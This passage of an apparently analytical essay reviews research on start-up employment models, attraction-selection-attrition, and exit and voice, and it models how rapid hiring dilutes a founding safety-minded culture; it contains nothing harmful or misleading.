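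They then reported that turnover in a firm that had changed on all three dimensions would be 3.92 points higher than in one that had changed on none. This is a mistake, and it makes their own result look much weaker than it is. They multiplied 0.66 by three and squared the answer, but the square of a difference is not the difference between two squares. The constant in their equation is 2.594, so predicted turnover in an unchanged firm is 2.594 squared, or 6.7%. With all three dimensions changed it is 4.574 squared, or 20.9%. The gap is about 14 points. Even a single changed dimension raises predicted turnover by nearly four points. (Squaring an average square root gives rates that are a little low, but this should not affect the gap much.)

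Differences of this size soon change who works at a company. Baron and colleagues calculate that 57% of an original group of employees remain after four years if turnover is 13% a year, but fewer than 30% remain if it is 26%.

#### Old guard or new recruits?

The firms did not report which employees had left, so the researchers inferred this from the remaining staff's length of service. For each dimension of the employment model that had changed, the share of employees with six months' service or less was about five percentage points higher, and the share with at least five years' service was between four and five points lower. This held after they allowed for recent turnover. They concluded that long-serving staff had probably left disproportionately, and called this "old guard disenchantment".

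The pattern suggests that turnover was higher among longer-serving staff than among recent recruits. This counts against another plausible explanation, that people joined expecting the old model and quickly left when they found the new one. They could have made that mistake because a firm's reputation changes slowly. But a burst of hiring would also increase the share of new staff, and controls for a firm's size may not fully account for it. Baron and colleagues say they cannot draw strong conclusions here. If their interpretation is right, a change of blueprint drives out many of the people who could have passed on the old culture, roughly as we would expect from the attraction-selection-attrition model.

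#### Changing the boss or changing the deal

Turnover was also higher in years when a firm changed its chief executive, but this link was no longer statistically clear once Baron and colleagues accounted for whether the blueprint had changed. New chief executives seem to have raised turnover mainly by changing how the firm employed people.

Changing the employment model may have driven out more people when the first chief executive was still there. The researchers suggest that employees resent the change more when the person who made the original promises breaks them and then stays on as a daily reminder. The evidence is weak (a gap this large would arise by chance about one time in ten), but the effect, if real, would matter for companies whose founders expect to remain in control for a long time.

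#### Which changes hurt most

Firms that abandoned the star or commitment blueprint seemed to suffer most, while leaving bureaucracy seemed to do no harm, but these findings rest on very few firms. Only five moved from star or commitment to something outside the five types, one went from star to bureaucracy, and one went from bureaucracy to engineering. The evidence is better for the sixteen firms that took the usual route to bureaucracy, from engineering or from no clear type. They had higher turnover than similar firms that had not changed models.

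Firms that had been bureaucratic from the start had turnover as low as that of any other stable type, which surprised Baron and colleagues because Silicon Valley engineers were supposed to hate bureaucracy. One founder, who had worked for large technology companies, wrote an employee handbook in the first year and introduced written performance evaluations well before the firm was big enough to need them. The researchers suspect that such founders hired people who were ready for a larger organization. If so, it may be easier to begin with formal rules than to impose them later on people who joined a firm without any. The same could apply to safety reviews, though the researchers did not test this.

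Turnover in turn seemed to hurt business. Among 54 firms with complete data, those that lost more staff had slower revenue growth over the next two years.

#### Which came first?

Baron and colleagues did not know when each firm had changed its employment model, so staff may already have been leaving and managers may have changed the model to keep them. When the researchers looked for evidence of this in their interviews, they found many complaints that a change of culture had been divisive, but nobody said that the firm had changed its model because of turnover. Some changes would also have been unlikely ways to keep engineers, such as moving to an autocratic model. These are sensible replies, but settling the question would require recording each firm's model first and then tracking turnover.

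### Failure, listing and market value

Hannan and colleagues followed the firms until June 2001, through the technology boom and the start of the crash. They counted a firm as a failure if it closed, disappeared without a trace, or sold itself in what commentators described as a defeat. By this definition, 28 of the 154 firms with usable data failed.

Firms that had changed their blueprint were roughly three times as likely to fail in any given month as otherwise similar firms that had not. The increase was almost the same whether or not the firm had also hired an outside chief executive. Hiring an outsider without changing the blueprint made no clear difference. The estimate is imprecise because so few firms failed, and the data are compatible with anything from a very slight increase to about a ninefold one.

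Neither a new blueprint nor an outside chief executive had a clear effect on a firm's chances of listing on the stock exchange, although the researchers had also expected firms that changed their blueprint to be slower to list. Of the 119 firms that could still list, 42 did.

After the firms went public, market value grew about 5% a month more slowly in those that had changed their blueprint under existing leaders, and about 3% more slowly in those that had also hired an outsider. Hannan and colleagues compounded the 5% over three years and concluded that a firm with a stable blueprint would be worth 5.8 times as much as one that had changed. Rigoglioso repeated this as "nearly six times". But the calculation treats every month's loss as permanent. In their own equation, a gap between two firms' (logged) values shrinks by about 2% each month, which reduces the three-year difference to about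 3.6 times. That is still a very large difference, and it comes from only 42 firms in one of the most volatile periods in the history of technology stocks.

The researchers looked at turnover, survival and market value, but not at safety outcomes such as recalls or injuries, although about one firm in seven worked in medical technology or biotechnology, where a faulty product can kill someone. A firm can do well on all three measures while becoming careless. The results give founders a commercial reason to honour the original deal with their employees, but that helps safety only if safety was part of the deal.

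### Do commitment firms never fail?

The project is best known for the success of the commitment firms it studied. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Commitment Counts* reported that they were the fastest to go public, and later data support this. In any given month, a firm that began with a commitment blueprint was about three times as likely to go public as one that began with an engineering blueprint. Popular accounts often add that no commitment firm failed.

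None of the 11 commitment firms in the study failed, but this could be luck. Across the whole sample, 28 of 154 firms failed, or about 18%. If commitment firms had the same 18% risk, the chance that all 11 would survive would be 0.82^11, or about 11%. The result is encouraging, but 11 firms are too few to show that commitment firms never fail.

The paper's estimate for commitment firms has a test score of −22.5, which may mislead readers because anything beyond about −2 normally counts as significant. The score is so extreme only because there were no failures. The estimated risk is then close to zero, and the usual measure of uncertainty is meaningless. Hannan and colleagues explain that very large negative numbers in their tables mean that no events occurred.

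A company had to survive and reach ten employees before it could enter the study, so any commitment firm that collapsed in its first year is missing. The perfect survival record also includes four firms, out of 11, that had changed their blueprint by the time of the interview.

*Walking the Talk* (Burton and O'Reilly, 2004) separated what leaders said they valued from what their firms did, such as training staff, sharing information and hiring for fit. Both the values and the practices were associated with fewer failures and more stock market listings, and each seemed to strengthen the other. The study comes from the same project, so it doesn't provide independent confirmation, and it covers only 101 firms, with 15 failures and eight commitment firms. Its more useful finding may be that commitment values and practices were only weakly related, and sometimes negatively, so leaders who described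 their firm as a family did not reliably run it like one.

Other parts of the popular story have less support. In the 2006 analysis, star firms had an estimated risk of failure about 70% lower than that of engineering firms, though with 13 star firms this could easily be chance. Adam Smith, Esq. (2016), a blog about the business of law, nevertheless claimed that star firms "failed in record numbers". Neither bureaucracies nor autocracies differed clearly from engineering firms, and the estimated risk for bureaucracies was, if anything, lower, although Rigoglioso wrote that these two types had the highest failure rates. About half the start-ups did cease to exist, as the blog said, but most of those were acquired or merged, and many of the deals were successes.

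### Trouble as a hidden cause

The most serious doubt about the failure result is that something else may have caused both the change of blueprint and the failure. For example, if a firm is running out of money, its investors might insist on tighter control, and the chief executive might drop the talk of family and bring in time sheets. If the firm closes a year later, the shortage of money may fully explain the closure, even though the change of blueprint came first.

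Hannan and colleagues considered whether a changed blueprint was a sign of some deeper weakness in the firm. They allowed for revenue, industry, venture capital and the state of the stock market. A firm's industry, revenue and age helped predict whether it would change its blueprint, but they found nothing else that did. In the earlier work on turnover, the effect of a changed blueprint remained after controlling for office closures, lawsuits and large losses. Firms that had changed their blueprint were also worth no less than others on their first day of trading. They argue that if these firms had been weaker, investors should have noticed and paid less.

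The argument about investors is ingenious, but it applies only to firms healthy enough to go public, so it is little help in understanding those that failed while still private. Revenue is also a poor guide to how much money a start-up has left, and the researchers found no revenue figures for about a third of the months they studied and counted revenue in those months as zero.

The firms that changed their blueprint were probably in worse shape, on average, than those that kept it. Hannan told Rigoglioso that firms often changed how they managed people to cut costs, and the interviews suggested that some had moved to tighter control under pressure from investors, particularly when money was short. Changing the blueprint may still have hurt these firms, but a healthy firm that did the same would probably face less than three times the usual risk of failure.

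## Attraction, selection and attrition: how people are sorted into firms

When the Stanford firms changed how they employed people, more of their staff left, and longer-serving staff probably left disproportionately. Benjamin Schneider, who devised the ASA model, believed that such movements, repeated over years, make organizations what they are. Schneider (1982), in *Interactional Psychology and Organizational Behavior*, argued that people choose their situations. He was objecting to the approach of most of his colleagues in the early 1980s, who explained behavior at work by the situation, such as the job, the boss or the pay. Hardly anyone gets a job at random, so experiments that randomly assign people to conditions remove the process that interested him.

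### The argument, and an imagined applicant

Schneider argued in 1987 that founders set up an organization to pursue goals that reflect their own personalities and values, and hire people to help. The rest of the argument depends on one premise, that people like to work with others who resemble them. This preference affects where people apply and whom existing members choose. It also makes new hires who fit poorly uncomfortable enough to leave, mostly early on.

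Schneider (1983) took the last and boldest step in *Work Context Interactions, Work Climate and Turnover*, arguing that an organization's goals, technology and structure are best seen as results of who its members are and what they choose. On this view, a company has a thick rulebook because careful people wrote one, and the rulebook does little to make anyone careful.

Suppose Ruth tests software for a bank. She reads about a young company where testers can stop a release, and whose founders left a rival because it rushed its products. She applies there and ignores two faster-moving competitors that also need testers. At the interview she describes how she once held up a payment system for three weeks over a fault that appeared once in ten thousand transactions. The interviewers like her for it, since each of them has a similar story. A man who joins in the same month finds the company's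 reviews maddening and leaves within a year. Ruth stays and soon interviews applicants herself, and she warms to the ones who have also delayed a project.

A firm can end up with mostly people like Ruth even if nobody intends it and no stage is very selective. Suppose that half of all software testers share Ruth's priorities. Compared with the other half, they are 1.5 times as likely to apply, 1.2 times as likely to get an offer if they apply, and 1.2 times as likely to be at the firm three years later if they get an offer. These ratios multiply to 2.16, so people like Ruth would make up 68% of the testers who remain. But if one stage favored the other half instead, it could cancel out the effect of the other two.

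### Are the members of an organization alike?

The largest test compared organizations at a single point in time. *Personality and organizations* (Schneider, Smith and colleagues, 1998) used personality questionnaires that nearly 13,000 managers from 142 American organizations had filled in during leadership courses. Managers' personalities differed between organizations and between industries. However, with a sample this large, even a very small difference would be statistically significant.

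Jackson, Brett and colleagues (1991), in *Some Differences Make a Difference*, looked at background instead of personality. They followed 939 executives in the top management teams of 93 American bank holding companies from 1985 to 1988. Which company an executive worked for accounted for about 24% of the variation in six characteristics: age, years with the company, level of education, business training, military service and experience in other industries. Assigning the executives to teams at random would account for about 10% of the variation, so the figure after allowing for chance is nearer 15%.

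The study's great strength is that a bank can't give its executives a university degree or a war record after they arrive, so most of this likeness must come from who joined and who left. But the likeness could arise without anyone preferring people like themselves. A bank that hired heavily in one decade will have many executives of the same age, and men of the same age are more likely to have served in the same war.

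Comparisons of this kind also don't test the central claim that members grow more alike over time. Oh, Han and colleagues (2018) point out in *Do birds of a feather flock, fly, and continue to fly together?* that two organizations can differ a lot on average while the people inside each one vary widely. A single measurement can't show whether they used to vary more. They therefore measured personality repeatedly in three South Korean companies: a manufacturer, a bank and a drug maker. According to Fox School of Business' *Do Birds of a Feather Fly to Work Together?*, an account from the university where three of the researchers worked, it was the first study to follow the process over time.

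The spread of personalities shrank, most of all for extraversion. Selection accounted for most of the narrowing within companies, while attraction contributed most to the differences between them. Companies grew most different in neuroticism, the tendency to be anxious and easily upset.

Interviewers everywhere may like outgoing people, which could explain the first result. If so, each company would become more uniform without becoming more distinctive, unlike in Schneider's account, where founders' character spreads through their own firm. Three companies are also a very small sample to generalize from.

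#### A null result from an oil company

The clearest evidence against the hypothesis concerns attrition. Bretz and Dreher (1990), in *Reframing Turnover/Personality Research in the Context of the Attraction-Selection-Attrition Hypothesis*, used the records of a multinational oil company that had tested 529 new managers, professionals and technical staff on ten traits in the mid-1960s. Fifteen years later, 174 of them were still there. Neither their average scores nor the spread of their scores differed clearly from those of the people who had left, although the hypothesis predicts that misfits leave and that those who stay are more alike than the original group.

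Bretz and Dreher wrote that they could have detected virtually any effect, because their sample gave them a 90% chance of finding one that explained just 1% of the variation. But the calculation needs the average size of the four groups they compared, which was 132, and they used 356, which counts people again at each stage they survived. With 132, the chance of finding such a small effect falls to a little under half. The chance of finding an effect that explained about 2% would still have been above 80%, so the result does count against any large tendency for misfits to leave. However, these odds apply to differences in average scores, whereas the homogeneity hypothesis is mainly about the spread of scores.

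*ASA Theory* (Billsberry, 2004) reviews two smaller studies that also failed to find an attrition effect. Among 344 managers in four British organizations, personality differed between organizations, but senior managers were no closer to their organization's typical profile than junior ones. Among 87 women who managed shops for the same bookseller, personality was not clearly related to length of service. Billsberry suggests that people may need to meet regularly to grow alike, and the shop managers rarely saw one another.

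### Which stage does the sorting?

#### Attraction

Real graduates seem to choose employers for their values, as Ruth did, less often than the theory requires. Bretz, Ash and Dreher (1988), in *Do People Make the Place?*, showed students filmed interviews with two invented employers, one that rewarded individual achievement and one that rewarded the success of the whole organization. Each student then accepted a job with one of them. The two groups differed on only one of fourteen psychological needs, the need for achievement. Chance alone would produce about one such difference in fourteen, although the researchers had predicted this one.

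Billsberry surveyed 621 applicants for graduate jobs at nine British utility companies and compared their values with those of students looking for work through university careers offices at the same time. A few groups of applicants initially seemed to fit the companies better than the students did, but the advantage disappeared when he compared applicants only with students who wanted the same kind of work, such as finance. In fourteen comparisons based on top managers' descriptions of their company's values, the applicants fitted better nine times and worse five times, and none of the differences was statistically significant. Most of the groups were small, so he could have missed a modest effect in any one of them.

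The heads of four careers offices explained to him that graduates decide what kind of work they want and then apply to every suitable employer that pays enough and is in the right place. Ruth might have applied simply because she was a tester and the company needed testers.

Occupation may also reconcile Billsberry's result with the Korean one. A manufacturer, a bank and a drug maker employ different mixes of occupations, so attraction could make their staff differ even if people had no preference among employers in the same industry. *Organization and Occupation Influences in the Attraction-Selection-Attrition Process*, a study of 681 people in five organizations, found that occupation can offset the organization's influence on which traits suit its staff. Jackson and Chung (2008), in *The People Make the Place Complicated*, warn that a researcher who doesn't record occupations may mistake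 a quarrel between, say, engineers and salespeople for a clash of personalities.

Utilities are a hard test for the theory, because few graduates could say how one electricity company's values differ from another's, and people can't seek out values they have never heard of. A company well known for its caution should attract more people who care about caution, at least until it becomes well known for other things too.

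#### Selection

In a companion study, *Selecting for Fit*, Billsberry (2004) followed 412 of the same applicants to see who got the jobs. He compared their values with the company's values as top managers described them, the department's values as its staff described them, and the staff's own personal values. Only fit with the staff's personal values was positively linked to getting an offer, and the correlation of 0.115 explained little more than 1% of the variation in outcomes. The correlation for fit with the top managers' description was 0.027, which is practically zero. Among candidates who had a first interview, those who passed fitted that description worse than those who failed.

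These effects are so small that some of them may be due to chance. If the pattern is real, interviewers choose people who resemble themselves, whatever the company's stated values, and a founder's values affect hiring only through interviewers who share them. Ruth would then help to preserve the culture as an interviewer mainly because she cares about faults herself, rather than because of the company's stated values.

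Fit mattered only once selectors and applicants had met, and made no difference at the shortlisting stage, when the selectors saw only application forms. Billsberry also describes an American study of 38 campus recruiters, in which the recruiters' general impression of whether a student would fit counted for more than how closely the student's values matched the company's. An applicant who seems likely to fit in may therefore do better than one who shares the company's values.

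Promotion from within seems to have a stronger effect. The banks that Jackson and colleagues studied filled 43% of new places in their top teams with their own employees, and members of the teams that relied more on internal promotion were more alike in age, business training, military service and experience in other industries. But executives who resembled the most senior members of a team were no more likely to be promoted to it. Only 5% of eligible executives were promoted to these teams during the study period, so the study could easily have missed a real preference for similar people.

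#### Attrition

The bank study also shows why departures don't always make a group's members more alike. About a third of the executives left their team within three years. Seven measures of how mixed a team was explained 22% of the differences in turnover between teams, but how much an executive differed from the rest of the team explained only about 4% of the variation in who left.

These percentages aren't strictly comparable, because one person's departure is much harder to predict than a team's overall rate. Still, if people of every kind are more likely to leave a mixed team, the team loses members without becoming more uniform. Jackson and Chung list this among the results that the ASA model does not explain.

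The evidence supports a modest version of the theory. Members of an organization are somewhat more alike than they would be by chance, and hiring probably contributes more to this than departures do. Much of the apparent loyalty to a company's character reflects people's choice of occupation.

### Personality and concern for safety

Most of these studies measured personality or background, which reveal little about how a person would weigh safety against speed. Two equally conscientious engineers could disagree about releasing a product with a rare fault because one feels responsible for the people it might hurt and the other for the customers waiting for it. A company could therefore fill up with calm, sociable, hard-working people while the proportion who would delay a product for safety reasons fell by half.

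Studies that failed to find sorting by personality don't rule out sorting by values. Bretz and Dreher themselves concluded that researchers should look at attitudes, values and interests. Billsberry measured values, but general ones that apply to most kinds of work. None of these researchers asked employees what they would give up for safety.

There is reason to expect stronger sorting on views about safety than on personality, at least where safety is the reason the company exists. An introvert can work happily for years among extraverts, but someone who thinks her employer is endangering the public will find it harder to stay. Someone who thinks the danger is imaginary will resent the delays that safety precautions cause.

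But disagreements about values may take a long time to appear. Jackson and Chung describe a study of teams in which visible differences, such as sex, affected how well the members worked together at first, while differences in attitude mattered more as time went on. The delay could be even longer for disagreements about safety, because colleagues may not discover them until a test result threatens a launch. Many may then discover them at about the same time, so departures over safety would come in bursts, which a fifteen-year average might hide.

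### Sorting or socialization?

People may also come to share values because they work together. In a study of an American women's college with a strong liberal tradition, the psychologist Theodore Newcomb found that many students from conservative families took up liberal attitudes to win acceptance from their classmates. A company could change its staff's values in the same way, and an outsider who surveyed them would find the same agreement as if the company had hired only people who already held those values.

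If likeness comes from sorting, founders must find people who already care about safety, and there may not be enough of them. If it comes from socialization, founders can hire talented people who have never thought much about safety. But socialization is easier to reverse. The students moved towards the majority view, and a few cautious recruits in a department where most people care mainly about sales would feel similar pressure to care less about safety.

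To tell the two apart, researchers have to measure people's values when they join and again later. Jennifer Chatman did this in a 1991 study of 171 new auditors at eight large American accounting firms. She asked the recruits to sort value statements by how well each described their ideal employer, and compared the results with how experienced staff described the firm. Recruits whose values matched the firm's on arrival adjusted more quickly, were more satisfied and stayed longer, as Schneider would expect. But those who were socialized most vigorously, for example by spending time with a mentor and going to the firm's social events, came to fit its values better than the others.

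So both processes were at work, even in the recruits' first year or so. The study is better evidence than most because it measured values and followed real careers. But it studied accountants, who share a professional training, and Billsberry notes that this makes it hard to separate attachment to a firm from attachment to accountancy.

Selection and socialization also reinforce each other. Schneider complained that studies of socialization treat recruits as blank slates and ignore how carefully recruits and organizations choose each other. Police academies, for example, put recruits through military-style training, but many of those recruits have already served in the armed forces. He cites research by Jeylan Mortimer and Jon Lorence, who followed workers for ten years and found that rewarding jobs strengthened the same values that had led people to choose them. On this evidence, socialization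 works best on people who are already inclined toward the organization's values. Founders who hope to convert indifferent recruits will probably achieve less than Newcomb's college did, because a company's staff go home in the evening.

### Who leaves first

In Schneider's model, people leave when they fit badly with the company as it is now. Staff who don't share the founders' concern for safety should therefore gradually go, but only while the company still acts on that concern. Suppose that six years after Ruth joined, new managers cut the three-week review to four days. The man who found the reviews maddening would now be comfortable there, and Ruth would fit badly even though she hadn't changed.

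*Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), by the economist Albert Hirschman, describes two ways members or customers can respond when an organization gets worse. They can leave, which he called exit, or they can complain and try to put things right, which he called voice. Hirschman had noticed that the Nigerian railways stayed bad even though lorries competed with them for freight, whereas economists generally expected the loss of customers to force a firm to improve. The customers who cared most about good service had switched to lorries. State support let the railways survive without these customers' money, but the railways had lost the people who would have complained most effectively.

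The same thing can happen to a company's staff. The people who care most about safety are likely to notice first when standards slip, and they mind most. If they are good at their work, other employers will want them. Each resignation may be reasonable, but it leaves fewer people to object to the next change, which makes that change easier to push through and gives the remaining objectors another reason to leave.

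A company's turnover rate, even a low one, doesn't show whether it is keeping the staff who are committed to safety. Suppose a company has 200 people, half of whom would put safety before commercial gain when the two conflict, and, for simplicity, that it hires nobody for five years. If 5% of the committed staff and 15% of the others leave each year, the *committed share*, the fraction of staff who would put safety first, rises to 64%. If the rates are reversed, it falls to 36%. In both cases the company loses 20 people in the first year and has 122 left after five.

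Hirschman illustrated his argument with cases and did not test it statistically. One good reason it might not hold is what he called loyalty, an attachment that makes people stay and fight for longer than is in their own interest. The employees who care most about a company's purpose are often the most attached to it. The Stanford finding about long-serving staff suggests that loyalty has limits, but it was an inference from length of service, and those employees may have left over lost friendships or duller work.

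Another reason applies only to organizations that can harm the public. An engineer who resigns from a company that she thinks could cause a catastrophe is still just as exposed to it, whereas a passenger who switches to the bus no longer suffers from the bad trains. Hirschman saw that people in the engineer's position have a strong reason to stay and use whatever influence they have. The same reasoning can keep them there too long. He discussed officials in the Johnson administration who doubted the Vietnam War but did not resign. Their colleagues came to treat them as licensed dissenters, whose objections everybody could predict and therefore discount.

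Employees who raise objections have more influence when they might really leave. Managers can ignore someone who will never resign or who already has. A threat to resign is most effective when the person is hard to replace, or when several people would leave together. People can also protest by resigning and explaining why in public, as some have done at AI companies, but this puts pressure on the company only from outside.

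Exit therefore strengthens a founding culture while the company still acts on its founders' values, because the people who dislike those values have a reason to leave. It helps if they leave early. Schneider's 1983 report summarizes an experiment with 249 new bank tellers, some of whom received a realistic description of the job before they started. Those tellers were no less likely to leave, but the ones who left tended to do so during the first three weeks, while they were in training. Tellers who hadn't received the description more often left in the next twenty weeks. A company that tells recruits how slow its reviews are might similarly lose the impatient ones before they have much say in its decisions.

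Once the company's conduct has moved away from its founders' values, attrition weakens the founding culture instead, because the people who still hold those values tend to leave. The ASA cycle still makes members more alike, as Schneider described, but around the company's new priorities. His model therefore does not guarantee that members will keep resembling the founders.

### The cost of sameness

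Schneider warned that the cycle can lead organizations into narrow niches and then into decay, because people who think alike are slow to notice when the world has changed. He argued that organizations must protect themselves by attracting, selecting and keeping newcomers who reject their norms and push them to change.

The wider evidence on mixed workforces is less one-sided. Jackson and Chung reviewed it and concluded that diversity can increase conflict and turnover and make groups less cohesive, but is also associated with more innovation and better strategic decisions. Much of this research concerns age, sex and professional background, so it applies only indirectly to differences of opinion about risk.

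Shared worries can be a danger to a company that is trying to prevent accidents, because people who share a worry tend to expect the same things to go wrong. If everyone joined because they fear that criminals will misuse the product, they may build excellent defences against criminals and overlook a fault that injures ordinary customers. They may also trust one another too readily. When Ruth's colleagues all believe that the company is careful, a tester who finds nothing wrong is likely to hear "good" rather than "are you sure?" A colleague who thinks most of the reviews are a waste of time could be useful, because he will ask which of them have ever caught anything.

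A company could have staff who agree about how much safety matters but disagree about almost everything else, including what is dangerous and which precautions work. This is hard to arrange in practice, because an interviewer who warms to people with stories like her own will probably select for similar stories, training and phrasing as well as for concern about safety. She may turn down a railway accident investigator who cares about safety as much as she does but talks about it differently.

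Schneider's remedy also conflicts with his own model. If misfits tend to leave, newcomers hired to challenge an organization's norms should be among the first to go. To keep them, managers would have to give them some protection and sometimes act on what they say. Otherwise those who stay may end up like Hirschman's licensed dissenters, who attend every meeting but have no effect on decisions.

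## How growth dilutes a founding culture

A founding culture can weaken even if nobody who holds it leaves. Imagine that a company of 200 people grows to 5,300, that all of the original staff stay, and that none of them changes her mind. Newcomers now outnumber them by more than 25 to one, so what most of the company believes depends on the newcomers. *Cultural dilution* is a fall in the committed share as an organization grows. (It has nothing to do with the dilution of a shareholding, which happens when a company issues more shares.)

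Simple arithmetic shows how far the committed share is likely to fall and what could stop it. All the inputs are illustrative, although 5,300 is about Anthropic's headcount when it listed.

### A model of the committed share

At the start of a year, a company has N employees, of whom a share s are committed. During the year a fraction a of the committed staff leave, and so does a fraction b of the others. Of the others who stay, a fraction k become committed. (This is a net figure, so k is negative if more people lapse than convert.) The company also hires H people, of whom a share h are committed. At the end of the year the committed share is

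[sN(1 − a) + k(1 − s)N(1 − b) + hH] ÷ [sN(1 − a) + (1 − s)N(1 − b) + H]

The first bracket counts the committed staff and the second counts everyone.

If both groups leave at the same rate and nobody converts, this is just a weighted average of the staff who stay and the hires. As long as h remains the same, the committed share after any number of years is

h + (s₀ − h) × f

where s₀ is the share at the start and f is the fraction of current employees who were there at the start. Growth pushes f towards zero, so the committed share drifts towards h, whatever the founders were like.

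Suppose 90% of the original 200 are committed and nobody leaves. If half of the 5,100 hires are committed, the company has 180 + 2,550 committed people out of 5,300, or about 52%. If 80% of the hires are committed, the share is about 80%. The original team makes very little difference. With half the hires committed, the share would still be 52% if all 200 had been committed, and 48% if none had.

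Much of the fall in the committed share happens early. In the example with half the hires committed, the share is 70% when the company reaches 400 people, 60% at 800 and 55% at 1,600. The first 200 hires are only about 4% of the total but account for about half of the eventual fall. Still, being choosier about those 200 would mostly delay the fall. If every one of them were committed and later hires were not chosen any differently, the final share would be about 53%.

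The exception is when early employees influence who joins later. If new hires always match the existing staff, h equals s and there is no dilution. This could partly explain why the companies Li and colleagues studied kept much of their cultural character for a decade, when dissimilar recruits would have eroded it.

Differences in exit rates also change the culture, but slowly. Suppose the company stops growing at 5,300 people and only replaces those who leave, and half of its hires are still committed. If 5% of committed staff and 15% of the others leave each year, the committed share rises from 52% to 67% in ten years and eventually approaches 75%. If the rates are reversed, it falls to 34% in ten years and eventually approaches 25%. In a company that triples within a year, the same difference in exit rates changes the share by less than one percentage point, because new hires far outnumber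 the people who leave. A fast-growing company therefore can't rely on people who fit badly leaving to preserve its culture.

### What a hiring test can do

In the simple version of the model, the founders' best chance of preserving the culture is to raise the share of committed people among hires. They could do this with an interview that tests whether candidates would put safety first. Suppose 80% of committed applicants and 20% of the others pass, and the company hires everyone who passes.

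Suppose a company's interview passes 80% of applicants who are committed to safety and 20% of those who aren't. If 200 of every 1,000 applicants are committed, 160 of them pass, along with 160 of the other 800, so half of the hires are committed. Later the company becomes famous, or its shares become valuable, and it attracts many more people who have other reasons for applying. If only 50 of every 1,000 applicants are now committed, 40 of them pass, along with 190 of the other 950, so only 17% of the hires are committed. The interview is as accurate as before, and the company may not notice the change because everyone it hires has still passed.

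The reason is easier to see in terms of odds. Committed applicants are four times as likely to pass this interview, so the odds that a person is committed are four times as high among hires as among applicants. Odds of 1 to 4 among applicants become even odds among hires, but odds of 1 to 19 become only 4 to 19. For 80% of hires to be committed, as in the more hopeful example above, half of the applicants would have to be committed.

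Candidates also learn what interviewers want to hear. If coaching lets 40% of the uncommitted applicants pass, passing the interview only doubles the odds that an applicant is committed. The committed share of hires then falls from 50% to 33% when a fifth of applicants are committed, and from 17% to under 10% when a twentieth are.

Even without coaching, these figures are probably optimistic. In the example, when a fifth of applicants are committed, the correlation between being committed and passing the interview is about 0.5. The strongest correlation Billsberry found between graduates' values and job offers was 0.115. If an interview with that correlation passed the same number of people, about 27% of hires would be committed. The comparison is rough because the utility companies in that study weren't trying to select for concern about safety.

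Adding a second interview that was as accurate as the first and made unrelated mistakes would raise the 17% to 46%. But the company would then hire only 70 of every 1,000 applicants instead of 230, so it would need about 73,000 applicants to fill 5,100 jobs instead of about 22,000. The mistakes are also likely to be related, because someone who has learned to talk convincingly about safety can do it twice. Checking what candidates did in earlier jobs might help more, since having once held up a release is harder to fake.

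### When newcomers change

If nobody leaves or converts, the speed of growth doesn't affect the share of committed staff. Two companies that hire the same kinds of people and reach the same size end up with the same share, whether they take three years or thirty. Speed does matter if recruits tend to adopt the majority view, as the students at Newcomb's college did.

Two hypothetical companies each start with 200 people, 90% of them committed to safety, and grow to 3,200. One doubles every year for four years, and the other quadruples every year for two. At both, 40% of hires are committed to safety. Each year, after the new hires arrive, half of the people in the minority on safety switch to the majority's side. Nobody else changes sides, and nobody leaves.

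The company that doubles always has a committed majority while newcomers make up their minds, and it finishes with 71% of its staff committed. The company that quadruples has a narrow committed majority of 52.5% in its first year. In the second year 2,400 people arrive, the committed share falls to just under 49%, and half of the committed newcomers lapse, so the company finishes at 34%. Without any conversion, both companies would have finished at 43%.

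Real recruits don't all switch at 50%, and a more gradual rule would shrink the difference. But socialization can protect a founding culture or speed up its loss, depending on whether newcomers arrive faster than existing staff can absorb them.

#### Harrison and Carroll's simulation

The sociologists J. Richard Harrison and Glenn Carroll modelled this problem in a 1991 paper called *Keeping the Faith*. In *Culture and Demography in Organizations* (2006), they later applied the approach to growth, decline, mergers and terrorist networks. The model's three components are hiring, socialization and turnover. It gives each member a level of *enculturation*, roughly how fully she has taken up the organization's culture, rather than dividing people into committed and uncommitted.

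Carroll told Stanford Graduate School of Business (2006) that he and Harrison preferred counting people to interpreting what their cultures mean because people can always find a story to justify a merger. They can say that similar cultures will fit together or that different ones will complement each other. With a model based on hiring and departures, researchers have to commit to their assumptions in advance.

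Carroll and Harrison, in *The dynamics of cultural influence networks*, let every member influence every other. A person's enculturation changes in response to her colleagues, and the strength of each tie changes with how alike the two people are. Mäs, Flache and Kitts, in *Cultural Integration and Differentiation in Groups and Organizations*, use a related model and write the influence on person i as

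change in i's opinion = Σ wᵢⱼ(oⱼ − oᵢ) ÷ Σ wᵢⱼ + noise

Here oᵢ is her own opinion on a scale from 0 to 1, oⱼ is a colleague's opinion, and wᵢⱼ is the weight she gives to that colleague. If all the weights are positive, she moves to the weighted average of the opinions around her, apart from the noise.

Averaging of this kind makes people more alike, but it doesn't necessarily make them more committed. Suppose 100 long-serving employees score 0.9 for concern about safety, and 300 newcomers score 0.5. If everyone influences everyone else equally, they all end up at 0.6, the starting average. They end up at 0.9 only if the newcomers are impressionable and the long-serving staff are not. Otherwise, something besides colleagues' influence has to raise the average, such as training or the departure of people with low scores.

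Training can keep a company's culture stronger than that of its new hires for as long as the company grows, but faster hiring weakens the culture. A much simpler calculation than Harrison and Carroll's illustrates this. Suppose hires arrive with a culture score of 0.5, and each year training closes a fifth of the gap between every existing employee's score and 1. If a tenth of the staff are new each year, the average settles at 0.82. If half are new, it settles at 0.58. If the faster-growing company then stops hiring, its average rises to 0.67 after one year and 0.73 after two.

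Turnover raises the average score whenever the people who join score higher than the people they replace. In Carroll and Harrison's simulations, the influence network settled into a stable equilibrium, and when influence depended on people's cohorts, higher turnover made the network stronger, contrary to the common view that a strong culture requires people to stay. But a stronger network doesn't necessarily make staff more loyal to the founders, since colleagues who influence one another strongly could just as well agree to put speed ahead of safety.

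Simulations show only what follows from their assumptions, and small changes to a rule can reverse its effect, as in the example of the quadrupling company. In *Shape up or ship out*, Kitts and Trowbridge (2007) ran further experiments on a model of cultural transmission to test how robust the published conclusions about it were. The models are most useful for ruling out the idea that fast growth or high turnover must destroy a culture.

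#### Factions that an average conceals

Newcomers may also react against the people around them. Mäs and colleagues let the weights in their equation become negative when two people's opinions are far apart, so each pushes the other away. In the strongest version, this happens when their opinions differ by more than half the scale. Groups that started with a wide range of opinions tended to split into two opposed and increasingly extreme factions, while groups that started with small differences moved towards consensus.

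A company could have an average score of 0.5 for commitment to safety because all its staff are lukewarm, or because half care intensely and the other half are sick of hearing about it. These two companies would behave very differently when a test result threatened a launch. If people do react against hearing about safety repeatedly, pressing the founders' values on recruits who strongly disagree could make matters worse.

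### Growing a group in the laboratory

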